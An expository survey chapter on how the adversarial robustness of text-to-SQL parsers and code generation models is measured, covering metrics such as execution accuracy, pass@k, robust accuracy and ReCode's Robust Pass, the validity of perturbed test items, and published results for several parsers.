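# Adversarial robustness and accuracy in semantic parsing and code models

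## Semantic parsing, code generation and adversarial inputs

Semantic parsing translates a natural-language question into a formal representation that a machine can execute. This representation, called a logical form, may be a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, or an expression in a logical notation. In code generation, a related task, a model writes a program from a description of it. A computer can run the output of both tasks, so researchers can automatically check whether it is correct. Models for both tasks sometimes answer one wording of a request correctly and another wording of the same request incorrectly. In this field, robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct when the wording changes.

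### From a question to a query

A text-to-SQL model receives a question $q$ and a schema $S$, which lists the tables and columns of a database and the links between them. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, write the task as a search for the most probable query, $\hat{Q} = \arg\max_Q \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$. Take the question "what state has the smallest population", put to a database of US geography with a table called `state`. One correct translation sorts the states by population and keeps the first:

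```sql
SELECT state_name FROM state ORDER BY population LIMIT 1
```

Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022), in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, obtained this query from Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code. The reference query in the benchmark takes another route. With its table aliases removed, it reads:

```sql
SELECT state_name FROM state
WHERE population = (SELECT MIN(population) FROM state)
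```

The two queries return the same state unless two states tie for last place. Exact match, the simplest way of scoring, compares the text of the queries and would mark the first one wrong. Execution accuracy compares results instead. If $f(Q, D)$ is the result of running query $Q$ on database $D$, then over $N$ test questions

$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(\hat{Q}_i, D_i) = f(Q_i, D_i)\right],$$

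where $\hat{Q}_i$ is the model's query, $Q_i$ the reference query, and the bracket counts 1 when the results agree and 0 otherwise.

Execution accuracy tends to overstate how many queries are correct, because a wrong query can return the right result on one database by chance. Asked about "the Alton airport", for example, Codex once filtered on the airport code ALN, which appears nowhere in the question. A query like that can return the right row on one database and the wrong row after the contents change. To compute test-suite accuracy, the evaluator runs the predicted and reference queries on several databases with the same schema and different contents, and counts the prediction as correct only if the results agree on all of them. On the development set of Spider, a large text-to-SQL benchmark, Rajkumar and colleagues measured 67.0% execution accuracy for Codex and 55.1% test-suite accuracy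 for the same outputs. Test-suite accuracy can also reject acceptable queries. In a sample of 100 queries that ran but failed the test suites, a human annotator found 31% to be acceptable readings of the question.

*Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) lists false positives as the typical error of execution accuracy, even with test suites, and false negatives as the typical error of the clause-by-clause matching in Spider's original scoring. The choice of scorer can therefore change a result by ten points or more, as much as many of the effects reported in robustness studies, so results from studies that use different scorers are not directly comparable. Reference queries can also be wrong, and Dave and colleagues cite expert audits that found annotation errors in more than half of the instances examined in two newer benchmarks.

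### From a description to a program

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave Codex the first line of a Python function and its docstring, the English description that sits directly beneath that line. One of their shorter problems looks like this:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1.
    >>> incr_list([1, 2, 3])
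    [2, 3, 4]
    """
```

A correct completion is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, but so is a loop that appends each element plus one to a new list, as are countless other programs. Comparison with a reference solution therefore works badly here. Chen and colleagues checked this with BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably. They instead used unit tests, which run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected output.

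Their measure, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes all the tests. The evaluator samples $n \geq k$ programs for a problem, counts the number $c$ that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of $k$ programs from the $n$ contains only failures. With five samples of which two pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@3 is 0.9, since only one of the ten possible triples consists entirely of failures. The tempting shortcut $1-(1-0.4)^3$ gives 0.78, and Chen and colleagues show that this estimator is biased. The value of $k$ matters a good deal in practice. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

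Unit tests share the weakness of execution accuracy, because a wrong program can pass if the tests cover too few cases. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of security research on AI for code, that apparent gains often collapsed once EvalPlus added edge cases to the tests of existing benchmarks.

### The benchmarks

Six collections of problems supply most of the older measurements and several of the recent ones:

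- GeoQuery: 877 questions about US geography, over one database.
- Scholar: 817 questions about academic publications, over one database.
- ATIS: 5,280 questions from users of a flight-booking system, over one database.
- Spider: 10,181 questions over 200 databases in 138 subject areas.
- HumanEval: 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.
- MBPP: 974 crowd-sourced Python tasks with tests.

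The first three counts come from *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018), which cleaned and standardised the data. Other editions of the data differ slightly. *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback* (Iyer, Konstas and colleagues, 2017), the source of Scholar, used 880 GeoQuery questions and 5,418 from ATIS.

How a benchmark divides its training and test data affects what a score on it means. In the traditional split of GeoQuery, Scholar and ATIS, which Finegan-Dollak and colleagues call the question split, no question appears in both the training and test data, but the same SQL query often does, with different place names and a differently phrased question. Their alternative, the query split, keeps each query pattern in only one of the two sets. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) went further by testing models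 on databases absent from training, and the best model at the time reached 12.4% exact match. Dave and colleagues have since reported 91.2% on Spider for an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview, but the same agent scored 17.0% on Spider 2.0, a successor drawn from business databases that often have more than a thousand columns.

### When a change counts as a perturbation

The idea of an adversarial example comes from computer vision, where researchers found that noise too faint for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel an image. The faintness matters in that setting because a change nobody can see indisputably leaves the correct label the same.

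The size of an edit to a question or program is a poor guide to whether it changes the correct output. Replacing "smallest" with "largest" in "which state has the smallest population" makes a different query correct, so a parser should change its output. "Which state do the fewest people live in" shares few words with the original question but asks for the same thing. Similarly, replacing `<` with `<=` in code adds one character and can change what a program computes, while renaming a variable throughout touches many lines without affecting the result. A perturbation is a fair test only if the correct answer stays the same.

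*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a robustness benchmark for code generation, gives an example that meets this condition. An MBPP task asks for a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. InCoder-6B, a code model with six billion parameters, wrote a function that correctly returned true when the length of the list equalled the number of distinct values. Wang and colleagues then translated the docstring into another language and back, which reworded the request as "to see if all numbers differ from each other". The model now wrote a function that did the opposite, returning true when the two counts were unequal, even though three worked examples in the prompt showed the correct behaviour.

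Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, turned the condition into a formal definition. Let $x$ be a question and $y$ its correct logical form. Let $B(x)$ be the set of all changes to $x$ that the tester allows, and let $o$ be an ideal parser, one that always returns the correct logical form. The meaning-preserving perturbations are

$$S_{\text{perturb}}(x, y) = \{(\hat{x}, y) : \hat{x} \in B(x) \text{ and } o(\hat{x}) = y\}.$$

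For an actual parser $f$, the adversarial examples are the members of that set on which it fails:

$$S_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \{(\hat{x}, y) \in S_{\text{perturb}}(x, y) : f(\hat{x}) \neq y\}.$$

Suppose $B$ allows one word to be replaced. Then "what state has the smallest population" can become "what state has the lowest population" or "what state has the largest population". The ideal parser maps the "lowest" question to the same query as the original and the "largest" question to a different one, so only the "lowest" question stays in the set. It is an adversarial example if the parser under test gets it wrong.

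Whether an example is adversarial depends on the parser. Huang and colleagues tested three parsers and found that all three shared more than half of the adversarial examples on ATIS, but fewer than a quarter on JOBS, a set of questions about job listings. The definition does not require the parser to have answered the original question correctly, so the count includes questions that the parser could not answer in any wording. Robust accuracy removes these by considering only items the model originally got right.

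The test $f(\hat{x}) \neq y$ also depends on how the parser's output is compared with $y$. Huang and colleagues compared logical forms as written, which was reasonable for parsers trained on the benchmark's own notation. *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (Zhuo, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the definition to Codex. Codex's queries follow different naming conventions, so the paper used execution accuracy instead.

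No ideal parser exists, so human judgement has to take its place. Huang and colleagues showed pairs of questions to three crowd workers and kept a perturbed question when at least two of them judged its meaning unchanged. That left 83% of the questions with a substituted content word, 82% of those translated into another language and back, and only 61% of those with reordered words. Without the filter, the other 39% of the reordered questions would have gone into the test set with answers that might no longer be correct, and the parsers would have looked more fragile than they were.

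Small changes to function words such as "the" or "in" skipped this check because they were considered unlikely to alter meaning. Wang and colleagues also consulted annotators, who judged over 90% of the perturbed prompts equivalent to the originals. Zhuo and colleagues had experts pick the best of ten candidates for each question. Some doubtful items still get through, such as the reordered question "in s0, the lowest point in mississippi" in the data of Huang and colleagues. Bad test items may therefore account for a few points of any measured drop, so small differences between models are somewhat suspect.

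### Random changes and deliberate search

A tester can choose perturbations without looking at the model or choose them because they hurt its performance. Random and rule-based perturbations are chosen without looking at the model. Examples include deleting a function word, adding a typo, translating a sentence into another language and back, and changing `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase`. The tester can prepare these once and use the same set on every model, which makes the models easy to compare.

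In a search-based attack, the attacker tries a change to the input, checks whether the model's output gets worse, keeps the change if it does, and repeats. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which indicate the words whose replacement would raise the model's error most. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but this is enough to search by trial and error. Some attacks on program-understanding models look for harmful variable names this way.

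Most studies of parsers and code models, including several that use the word "adversarial" in the text or title, change inputs randomly or by rule. Huang and colleagues report a "success rate of black-box attack", but they compute it by selecting, from perturbations already prepared, those that increase the parser's loss, not by composing new questions in response to the parser. Wang and colleagues left out attacks that need feedback from the model because they take more computation and their results are hard to keep natural.

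Testing with random perturbations is sensible for someone who wants to know how a coding assistant copes with hurried typists and different naming conventions. It tells us little about adversarial robustness, because a model that rarely fails under random perturbation can still be almost certain to fail against an adaptive attacker. If a model fails on 5% of the rewordings of a given question, each independently of the others, a tester who draws one rewording at random will find a failure 5% of the time, while an attacker who can try fifty will find at least one about 92% of the time.

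### Accuracy and robustness

There is a decent argument that models with higher benchmark scores should also be more resistant to adversarial inputs. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues point out that a question split mostly measures whether a system recognises known queries in new phrasings. A model that does well on such a split has already coped with a good deal of natural variation in wording, which is a kind of robustness.

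The same paper describes a simple system that picks a memorised query template and fills the slots with words from the question. The system cannot produce a new query, but it was competitive with earlier work on several datasets. This is a reason to doubt high scores, which can come from regularities in the benchmark that a rewording destroys. Huang and colleagues found that the parser with the higher standard accuracy did not always do better on perturbed questions, and they cite an earlier argument by Tsipras and others that standard and robust accuracy can conflict in classifiers. Wu and colleagues likewise describe cases in which higher accuracy may go with weaker robustness.

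Part of the disagreement is about how to calculate robustness. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 80% under perturbation and another falls from 60% to 55%. The first answers far more of the perturbed questions correctly, but it loses more points and a larger share of its original score.

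## How robustness is measured

To measure robustness, a tester runs a model on a set of items and then on perturbed versions of them. If each item has one perturbed version, it falls into one of four groups: the model is right on both versions, right only on the original, right only on the perturbed version, or wrong on both. The usual measures combine these four counts in different ways, so two measures can rank the same pair of models differently even when they use the same counts.

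### Accuracy on perturbed items

Standard accuracy, $A$, is the share of original items the model gets right. Perturbed accuracy, $P$, is the share of all perturbed items it gets right. Robust accuracy, $R$, is the share of items the model got right before perturbation that it still gets right afterwards. Suppose a parser answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After the questions are reworded, it gets 72 of those 80 right, plus 2 of the 20 it had got wrong. Its standard accuracy is 80%, its perturbed accuracy is 74% and its robust accuracy is 72/80, or 90%.

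Huang and colleagues defined both perturbed and robust accuracy for semantic parsers, and Zhuo and colleagues used the same pair for Codex. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) call these "post-perturbation accuracy" and "relative robustness accuracy" in *Dr.Spider*, a text-to-SQL robustness benchmark made from Spider. Their headline figure, however, is the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original score. The 14.0% "performance drop" of their most robust model is a fall from 76.6% to 65.9%, or 10.7 points.

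Attack success rate is the share of items on which an attack makes the model fail, but researchers disagree about which items to include. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, include only code snippets that the model originally classified correctly. Their success rate is therefore $1 - R$, which would be 10% for the parser above. Huang and colleagues instead include only the perturbed questions that raised the parser's loss, meaning that it gave the correct output a lower probability, and report the share of these that it parses incorrectly. That set can include questions the parser never answered correctly. Suppose the loss rose on 50 of the 100 questions, including the 8 that the parser newly got wrong and 15 that it got wrong both before and after rewording. The success rate would then be 23/50, or 46%, for the same parser and rewordings.

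The success rate also depends on the strength of the attack. Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, a small pretrained model of code, after training it to spot vulnerable C functions. An earlier attack, restricted to natural-looking variable names, succeeded on 35.7% of the functions. A greedy search, which renames the most influential variables first, succeeded on 49.4%. Adding a genetic algorithm where the greedy search failed raised the rate to 53.6%. CodeBERT's robust accuracy was thus 64%, 51% or 46%, depending on the attack, so a low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

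### Why the gap grows with accuracy

A simple identity links these quantities. Let $G$ be the share of initially wrong items that become right after perturbation. Out of $N$ items, $AN$ start out right, and $ARN$ of them stay right. The remaining $(1-A)N$ start out wrong, and $(1-A)GN$ of them become right. A perturbed item can be right in no other way, so dividing by $N$ gives

$$P = A \cdot R + (1-A) \cdot G.$$

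For the parser above, $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, as it should be.

The last term cannot be negative, so $P$ can never be below $A \cdot R$, which gives a quick check on published tables. On reordered GeoQuery questions, Huang and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 90.78% and a robust accuracy of 53.90% for a parser named Coarse2Fine. The product is 48.93%, exactly the perturbed accuracy they report, so the parser answered none of the questions it had originally got wrong correctly after they were reordered. For a plain sequence-to-sequence parser on the same dataset, also with reordered questions, the product of 90.07% and 38.21% is 34.4%, but the reported perturbed accuracy is 29.78%, which is impossible if the three figures describe the same questions and the same run. Several other entries in their tables also fall below the bound, some by more than five points, so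 small differences in robust accuracy there deserve little weight.

The identity also shows what happens to the gap between standard and perturbed accuracy:

$$A - P = A(1 - R + G) - G.$$

The factor $1 - R + G$ is positive unless the model keeps all its right answers and corrects none of its wrong ones. If $R$ and $G$ stay fixed, the gap therefore grows with $A$. Suppose two models each keep 80% of their right answers and correct 5% of their wrong ones. If one has a standard accuracy of 40%, its perturbed accuracy is 35%, a gap of 5 points. If the other has a standard accuracy of 90%, its perturbed accuracy is 72.5%, a gap of 17.5 points. The second gap is larger because the more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. A correlation between accuracy and gap is therefore not, on its own, evidence that higher accuracy reduces robustness.

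Many papers divide the gap by $A$ to get a relative drop, which removes only part of the problem:

$$\frac{A-P}{A} = 1 - R - G \cdot \frac{1-A}{A}.$$

If $G$ is zero, the relative drop equals $1 - R$ whatever the model's accuracy. Otherwise the last term reduces the drop, especially for weak models, which have many wrong answers and few right ones. The two models above have relative drops of 12.5% and 19.4%. A third model with the same $R$ and $G$ but a standard accuracy of 10% would score 12.5% after perturbation and appear to improve.

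### A comparison of two models

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 coding tasks. Model 1 solves 40 of them. After perturbation, it still solves 30 of those, plus 6 that it had failed. Model 2 solves 80 before perturbation. Afterward, it still solves 64 of those, plus 2 that it had failed.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 40% | 80% | Model 2 |
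| Perturbed accuracy | 36% | 66% | Model 2 |
| Robust accuracy | 75% | 80% | Model 2 |
| Gap | 4 points | 14 points | Model 1 |
| Relative drop | 10% | 17.5% | Model 1 |
| Changed outcomes | 16 tasks | 18 tasks | Model 1 |

Changed outcomes are the tasks that flip in either direction. Model 1 has 16 (10 losses and 6 gains) and Model 2 has 18 (16 losses and 2 gains). Each model does better on three measures, so either could be called the more robust one depending on the measure chosen.

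$G$ is 10% for both models, since 6 is a tenth of 60 and 2 is a tenth of 20. Model 1 loses a quarter of the tasks it had solved, but its six gains equal 15% of its original score and reduce the relative drop to 10%. Model 2 loses a fifth of its solved tasks, and its two gains offset 2.5% of its score.

The gap and the relative drop let gains offset losses. This is reasonable for predicting a benchmark score on messier inputs, but it is an odd way to define robustness, because a programmer whose request stops working after a typo is no better off when some other request starts to work. Perturbed accuracy is the natural measure for choosing a model to use. Robust accuracy comes closer to measuring whether correct answers depend on the wording. The count of changed outcomes treats gains as a sign of instability, which is defensible, but a model that fails every task in every wording has no changed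 outcomes.

Robust accuracy has its own defect, because each model's score covers a different set of tasks. Model 2's score covers 80 tasks, and the ones Model 1 cannot solve are probably harder. If Model 2 solves all 40 of the tasks Model 1 solves, and after perturbation still solves 36 of those and 28 of its other 40, its robust accuracy is 80% overall but 90% on the shared tasks, where Model 1 has 75%. Comparing models only on shared tasks avoids this problem but leaves fewer tasks to count, and the number can already be small. For a model that solves 20 of HumanEval's 164 problems, one changed outcome moves robust accuracy by five points.

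Random sampling can also look like fragility. Suppose a model solves every task with probability 0.8 and the tester runs the same prompts twice. Its accuracy is about 80% both times, so the gap is about zero, but its robust accuracy is only 80% and about 32% of outcomes change. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their main comparisons on *ReCode* by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. With sampling, a second run on the original prompts would show how much of the change is noise.

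### Worst-case scores

Wang and colleagues test robustness by making $s$ randomly perturbed versions of each prompt for each type of change. They count the model as robust on a prompt only if it solves every version. When the model writes one program per version, their first measure, Robust Pass, is the share of prompts on which the model is robust.

The general formula extends pass@k. The model writes $n$ programs for each version of a prompt $x$. Let $rc_s(x)$ be the number of positions $i$, from 1 to $n$, at which the $i$-th program is correct for all $s$ versions. Write $h(c) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ for the pass@k of a prompt with $c$ correct programs. Then

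$$\text{RP}_s\text{@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} h\big(rc_s(x)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. Suppose there are two versions and five programs for each. Programs 1, 2 and 3 are correct for one version, and programs 2, 3 and 5 for the other. Only positions 2 and 3 are correct for both, so $rc_2(x) = 2$ and Robust Pass at $k=1$ is 0.4, although each version alone has a pass@1 of 0.6. The matching of programs by position is arbitrary, because the third program for one version has no special connection with the third for another. If programs 1, 2 and 3 had been correct for both versions, the score would have been 0.6. Greedy decoding removes this ambiguity as well.

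Robust Drop expresses the fall from ordinary to worst-case accuracy as a share of ordinary accuracy:

$$\text{RD}_s\text{@}k = \frac{\text{Pass@}k - \text{RP}_s\text{@}k}{\text{Pass@}k}.$$

Robust Relative counts changes in both directions. With one program per prompt, it is

$$\text{RR}_s\text{@}1 = \frac{RC_s^{[-]} + RC_s^{[+]}}{N}.$$

Here $RC_s^{[-]}$ is the number of prompts that the model solves in the original form but fails in at least one perturbed version. $RC_s^{[+]}$ is the number that it fails in the original form but solves in at least one perturbed version. The measure thus scores losses by the worst version and gains by the best. For $n$ programs per prompt, Wang and colleagues count losses and gains among the programs for each prompt, $rc_s^{[-]}(x)$ and $rc_s^{[+]}(x)$, and use

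$$\text{RR}_s\text{@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\Big[h\big(rc_s^{[-]}(x)\big) + h\big(rc_s^{[+]}(x)\big)\Big].$$

This general version is no longer a share of prompts and can exceed 1. If a prompt has two programs, and one turns from right to wrong while the other turns from wrong to right, the prompt scores 2 at $k=2$. When Wang and colleagues drew 100 programs per prompt, Robust Drop stayed stable as $k$ grew, while Robust Relative rose.

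With a single perturbed version and one program per prompt, the three measures are just perturbed accuracy, the relative drop and the share of changed outcomes. They become stricter with more versions, because the model has one chance to fail on the original prompt and many on the perturbed ones. Robust Drop can therefore be large even if the perturbed versions are, on average, as easy as the original.

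If a model fails each version of a prompt with probability 2%, independently of the other versions, it passes all $s$ versions with probability $0.98^s$, which is 90% for five versions but only about 36% for fifty. The docstring score in *ReCode* nominally uses fifty versions, from ten kinds of change with five random seeds each. Scores from different numbers of versions are therefore not comparable, even when both are called Robust Pass.

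The nominal number of prompts can overstate how many are distinct. Three of the ten docstring changes, back-translation and the two changes of tense, involve no randomness, so all five seeds produce the same prompt for each. That leaves at most 38 distinct prompts. Only one of the six changes to code format, such as replacing spaces with tabs, is random, which leaves at most 10. A model with the same independent 2% failure rate on each distinct prompt would score about 46% on docstrings and 82% on format, without being any more sensitive to docstring changes. Part of any difference between these two categories may therefore come from the number of distinct prompts. The models' greater trouble with changes to code syntax is harder to explain this way, since that category has at most 26 distinct prompts.

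Real failures are not independent, because a difficult prompt tends to fail in many versions and an easy one in few or none. If the 2% of failures always fell on the same prompts, the other 98% of prompts would survive any number of versions. Robust Pass therefore depends on how often a model fails and how much its failures cluster. Wang and colleagues varied $s$ from 1 to 10 for one model and found that the drops grew with $s$ but showed signs of levelling off. They recommend five versions as a compromise between coverage and computing time.

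These measures are still in use. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies Robust Pass to a system that translates C programs into Rust. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) ranks models by Robust Pass and separates those with similar scores by Robust Drop, then by Robust Relative. Wang and colleagues recommended reporting all three. Ranking by Robust Pass gives the most weight to solving the perturbed tasks, which seems sensible, but a very accurate model can rank first despite a large Robust Drop.

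The abbreviation RD refers to two different metrics. Wang and colleagues use it for Robust Drop, while *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) and *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) use it for Relative Degradation, which compares ordinary pass@k before and after perturbation without taking the worst case across perturbations. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, and each of five perturbations makes it fail a different four of those 80. The model solves 76 tasks under any one perturbation, so its Relative Degradation is 5%. It solves only 60 tasks under every one of the five, so its Robust Drop is 25%.

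The two papers from 2026 also define pass@k by the model's $k$ highest-ranked outputs, whereas Chen and colleagues used a random sample. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* describes a value of 0 as no loss of performance. But a model also scores 0 if its losses and gains cancel out, no matter how many individual outcomes changed.

### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

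Every measure so far assumes that the recorded answer is still correct after the perturbation. For rewordings, only people can check this with much confidence. In Huang and colleagues' data, they rejected between 17% and 39% of rewordings, depending on the kind of change.

Human paraphrases can also change a question's meaning. Chang and colleagues asked crowd workers to write five paraphrases for each of 100 Spider questions. The workers saw a short description of the database but not its full schema. Experts found that only 270 of the 500 paraphrases (54%) kept the original meaning. Even the published examples include a doubtful case, in which "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" became "Show the number of airlines that have at least ten flights", which asks for a count instead of a list.

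Chang and colleagues used OPT, a language model with 66 billion parameters, to write 20 paraphrases of each question. An automatic filter removed those that seemed to change the meaning. Annotators who knew SQL reviewed the rest and accepted 63% as having both the right meaning and the intended type of rewording. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that their method works better than crowdsourcing, but the comparison is somewhat generous to their method because the generated paraphrases had already been filtered.

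Wang and colleagues showed 150 pairs of original and perturbed prompts to five programmers, who rated the meaning as totally changed, slightly changed or exactly preserved. For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five chose "exactly preserved". Perturbation can still introduce obvious errors, as in one of their examples, where synonym substitution turned a request to find long words in a string into a request for "all words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". A programmer might guess what this means, but "chain" is not a synonym for "string" in programming.

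Annotators also disagree with one another, so the share of valid items is only an estimate. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for the reviewers of *Dr.Spider*. For the ratings of meaning in *ReCode*, it was 0.66 on HumanEval prompts and 0.46 on MBPP prompts.

A computer can do part of the checking for changes to code. *Auto-SPT* (2025) has a language model write programs that transform code, then tries each transformation on 1,000 programs with unit tests. A transformation should alter a program's text while leaving its tests passing. This catches many mistakes, but only those that the tests cover.

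*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) suggests that checks of this sort are badly needed. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen applied 39 published transformations from four code repositories, all supposed to preserve behaviour, to C and C++ functions. They checked up to 20 transformed functions by hand for each transformation and found that 23 of the 39 (59%) had changed what a function did. One error was enough to exclude a transformation, so the share of transformed functions that were wrong may differ from 59%. One of the four repositories, NatGen, is also the source of three syntax changes that Wang and colleagues applied to Python in *ReCode*: inserting dead code, swapping operands, and converting between `for` and `while` loops. The errors in C and C++ may not carry over to Python, but published code for a transformation clearly does not guarantee that it preserves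 behaviour.

### How invalid items distort the measures

Suppose a rewording does change the meaning and the parser correctly answers the new question. The scorer compares this answer with the old one and marks it wrong. Take the parser from the start of this section, with 80 questions right, 72 kept and 2 gained. If 10% of the rewordings are invalid, spread evenly over the questions, and the parser answers these as worded, it will seem to keep 64.8 questions on average and gain 1.8. The measures then change as follows:

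| Measure | All items valid | 10% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed accuracy | 74% | 66.6% |
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 81% |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 19% |
| Gap | 6 points | 13.4 points |
| Relative drop | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| Changed outcomes | 10% | 17% |

Perturbed and robust accuracy each fall by a tenth, while the attack success rate nearly doubles and both the gap and the relative drop more than double. Measures of failure are distorted more because real failures are rare, so a modest number of false ones has a large effect.

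The distortion also differs between models. If a share $v$ of the items is invalid, perturbed accuracy falls by $v \cdot P$, so models with higher scores lose more points. Comparing gaps can therefore make accurate models look especially fragile. Robust accuracy shrinks by the same factor, $1 - v$, for every model that follows the altered wording, so those models keep the same ranking.

A parser that ignores the altered word gives the old answer, which the scorer marks as correct. For example, if the altered question asks for the number of airlines, a parser that returns a list of them is wrong but still gets credit. On invalid items, a system that relies on memorised query patterns may therefore outscore one that interprets the full question correctly.

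Invalid versions distort worst-case scores more, because a single one can make a model fail the whole item. If one version in ten were invalid at random, all versions would be valid for 59% of items with five versions, but for only about 0.5% of items with fifty. The effect on *ReCode* is surely smaller, because invalid versions probably cluster in a few kinds of change, and a prompt that annotators call slightly changed may still make the intended program clear. Even so, the 90% figure from its human check is less reassuring for a score that requires success on dozens of versions than for perturbed accuracy.

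A search-based attack can also change a program's meaning, because it looks for versions that change the model's output, and changing the meaning is an easy way to do that. Yang and colleagues guard against this by renaming only variables that the snippet defines and choosing names that occur nowhere else in it. The program then behaves as before, but the new name may still be one that a programmer would be unlikely to choose. Four participants rated 100 renamed snippets for naturalness and preserved meaning on a five-point scale. Snippets from Yang and colleagues' attack averaged close to 4, while those from an earlier attack that ignored naturalness averaged 1.86.

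If an error in the original benchmark's reference query or unit test makes every correct answer fail, the model gets the item wrong both before and after perturbation. This lowers standard and perturbed accuracy but leaves robust accuracy unchanged, because the item is not counted in its denominator.

Strict filtering can also make models look more robust than they are. In the study by Zhuo and colleagues, experts chose only from the ten of twenty candidates that a sentence-comparison model had rated most similar to the original question. This removes many invalid questions, but probably also valid ones with unusual wording, on which the parser would have been more likely to fail.

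## Semantic parsers given reworded questions

Huang and colleagues ran what they believed was the first study of neural semantic parsers under adversarial examples. They tested three small networks trained on each benchmark's own training questions. Seq2Seq, the simplest, treats parsing as translation and writes out a logical form symbol by symbol. Coarse2Fine first writes a rough sketch of the logical form, then fills in the details. TranX builds its output from grammar rules, which prevent ill-formed expressions.

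The parsers trained on 600 questions for GeoQuery, 500 for JOBS and 4,434 for ATIS, and the test sets held 280, 140 and 448 questions. The output was a logical expression, not SQL. For "what are the major river in ohio" (the missing plural is in the data), the reference is:

```text
(lambda $0 e (and (major:t $0) (river:t $0) (loc:t $0 ohio)))
```

This stands for everything that is major, is a river and lies in Ohio. When "main" replaced "major", all three parsers dropped the "major" condition, so their output covered every river in the state.

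### Small parsers trained on the benchmark

Four of the six perturbations in this study change single words by inserting a function word, deleting one, replacing one with another, or replacing a content word with a substitute that a language model proposes. The other two change the whole sentence, one by translating it into Russian, French or Japanese and back, and the other by reordering it. Back-translation turned "what state is the largest in population" into "state with the largest population", and reordering turned it into "the largest population is in what state". Some of the word-level changes produce questions that people are unlikely to type, such as "in what state is the largest in population".

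Coarse2Fine's accuracy before and after each change, in per cent, was as follows:

| Change | JOBS | GeoQuery | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function word inserted | 84.4 → 77.8 | 87.6 → 85.2 | 84.2 → 82.7 |
| Function word deleted | 84.2 → 81.5 | 85.7 → 72.6 | 83.1 → 73.2 |
| Function word replaced | 84.2 → 71.6 | 87.0 → 82.3 | 86.1 → 68.2 |
| Content word replaced | 79.1 → 76.9 | 87.4 → 70.9 | 85.6 → 68.9 |
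| Back-translation | 84.4 → 46.1 | 86.9 → 56.3 | 86.6 → 63.3 |
| Reordering | 84.9 → 48.8 | 90.8 → 48.9 | 87.0 → 52.1 |

Two of these perturbed scores, for deletion on GeoQuery and back-translation on ATIS, deserve less trust than the rest. They are six to eight points too low to be consistent with the robust accuracy that Huang and colleagues report for the same perturbations and datasets.

Sentence-level changes lowered accuracy by far the most. Reordering lowered Coarse2Fine's accuracy on GeoQuery by about 42 points, and the other two parsers dropped further, Seq2Seq from 90.1% to 29.8% and TranX from 93.6% to 41.1%. A reordered question keeps nearly all of its words, so the parsers must have relied heavily on word order. This is not very surprising for networks trained on 600 questions, many of which begin in the same few ways.

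The standard accuracies in the reordering row are also a little higher than those in most other rows. Crowd workers rejected 39% of the reordered questions, and the original versions of the remaining ones seem to have been slightly easier than average. It is unknown how well the parsers would have handled good reorderings of the harder questions.

The drops from function words are harder to interpret. On ATIS, replacing a function word lowered Coarse2Fine's score by 17.8 points, slightly more than replacing a content word did. Huang and colleagues take such results as a sign that parsers overfit to words that carry no meaning. But the function words included prepositions (one example inserts a second "from" into a question about flights), and prepositions matter a great deal in flight booking. Replacing "from" with "to" in a question about flights from Toronto changes its meaning. Crowd workers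 never checked the function-word changes, so some of this drop may come from parsers that correctly answered a changed question.

The next table pools all six kinds of change and counts every perturbed question equally. These parsers had no adversarial training.

| Dataset and parser | Standard accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOBS, Seq2Seq | 86.2% | 76.1% | 87.8% |
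| JOBS, Coarse2Fine | 83.6% | 72.4% | 86.0% |
| JOBS, TranX | 82.7% | 78.8% | 92.2% |
| GeoQuery, Seq2Seq | 85.5% | 72.6% | 83.1% |
| GeoQuery, Coarse2Fine | 87.2% | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| GeoQuery, TranX | 86.0% | 72.4% | 85.1% |
| ATIS, Seq2Seq | 70.7% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| ATIS, Coarse2Fine | 85.1% | 71.8% | 82.3% |
| ATIS, TranX | 78.5% | 64.9% | 83.1% |

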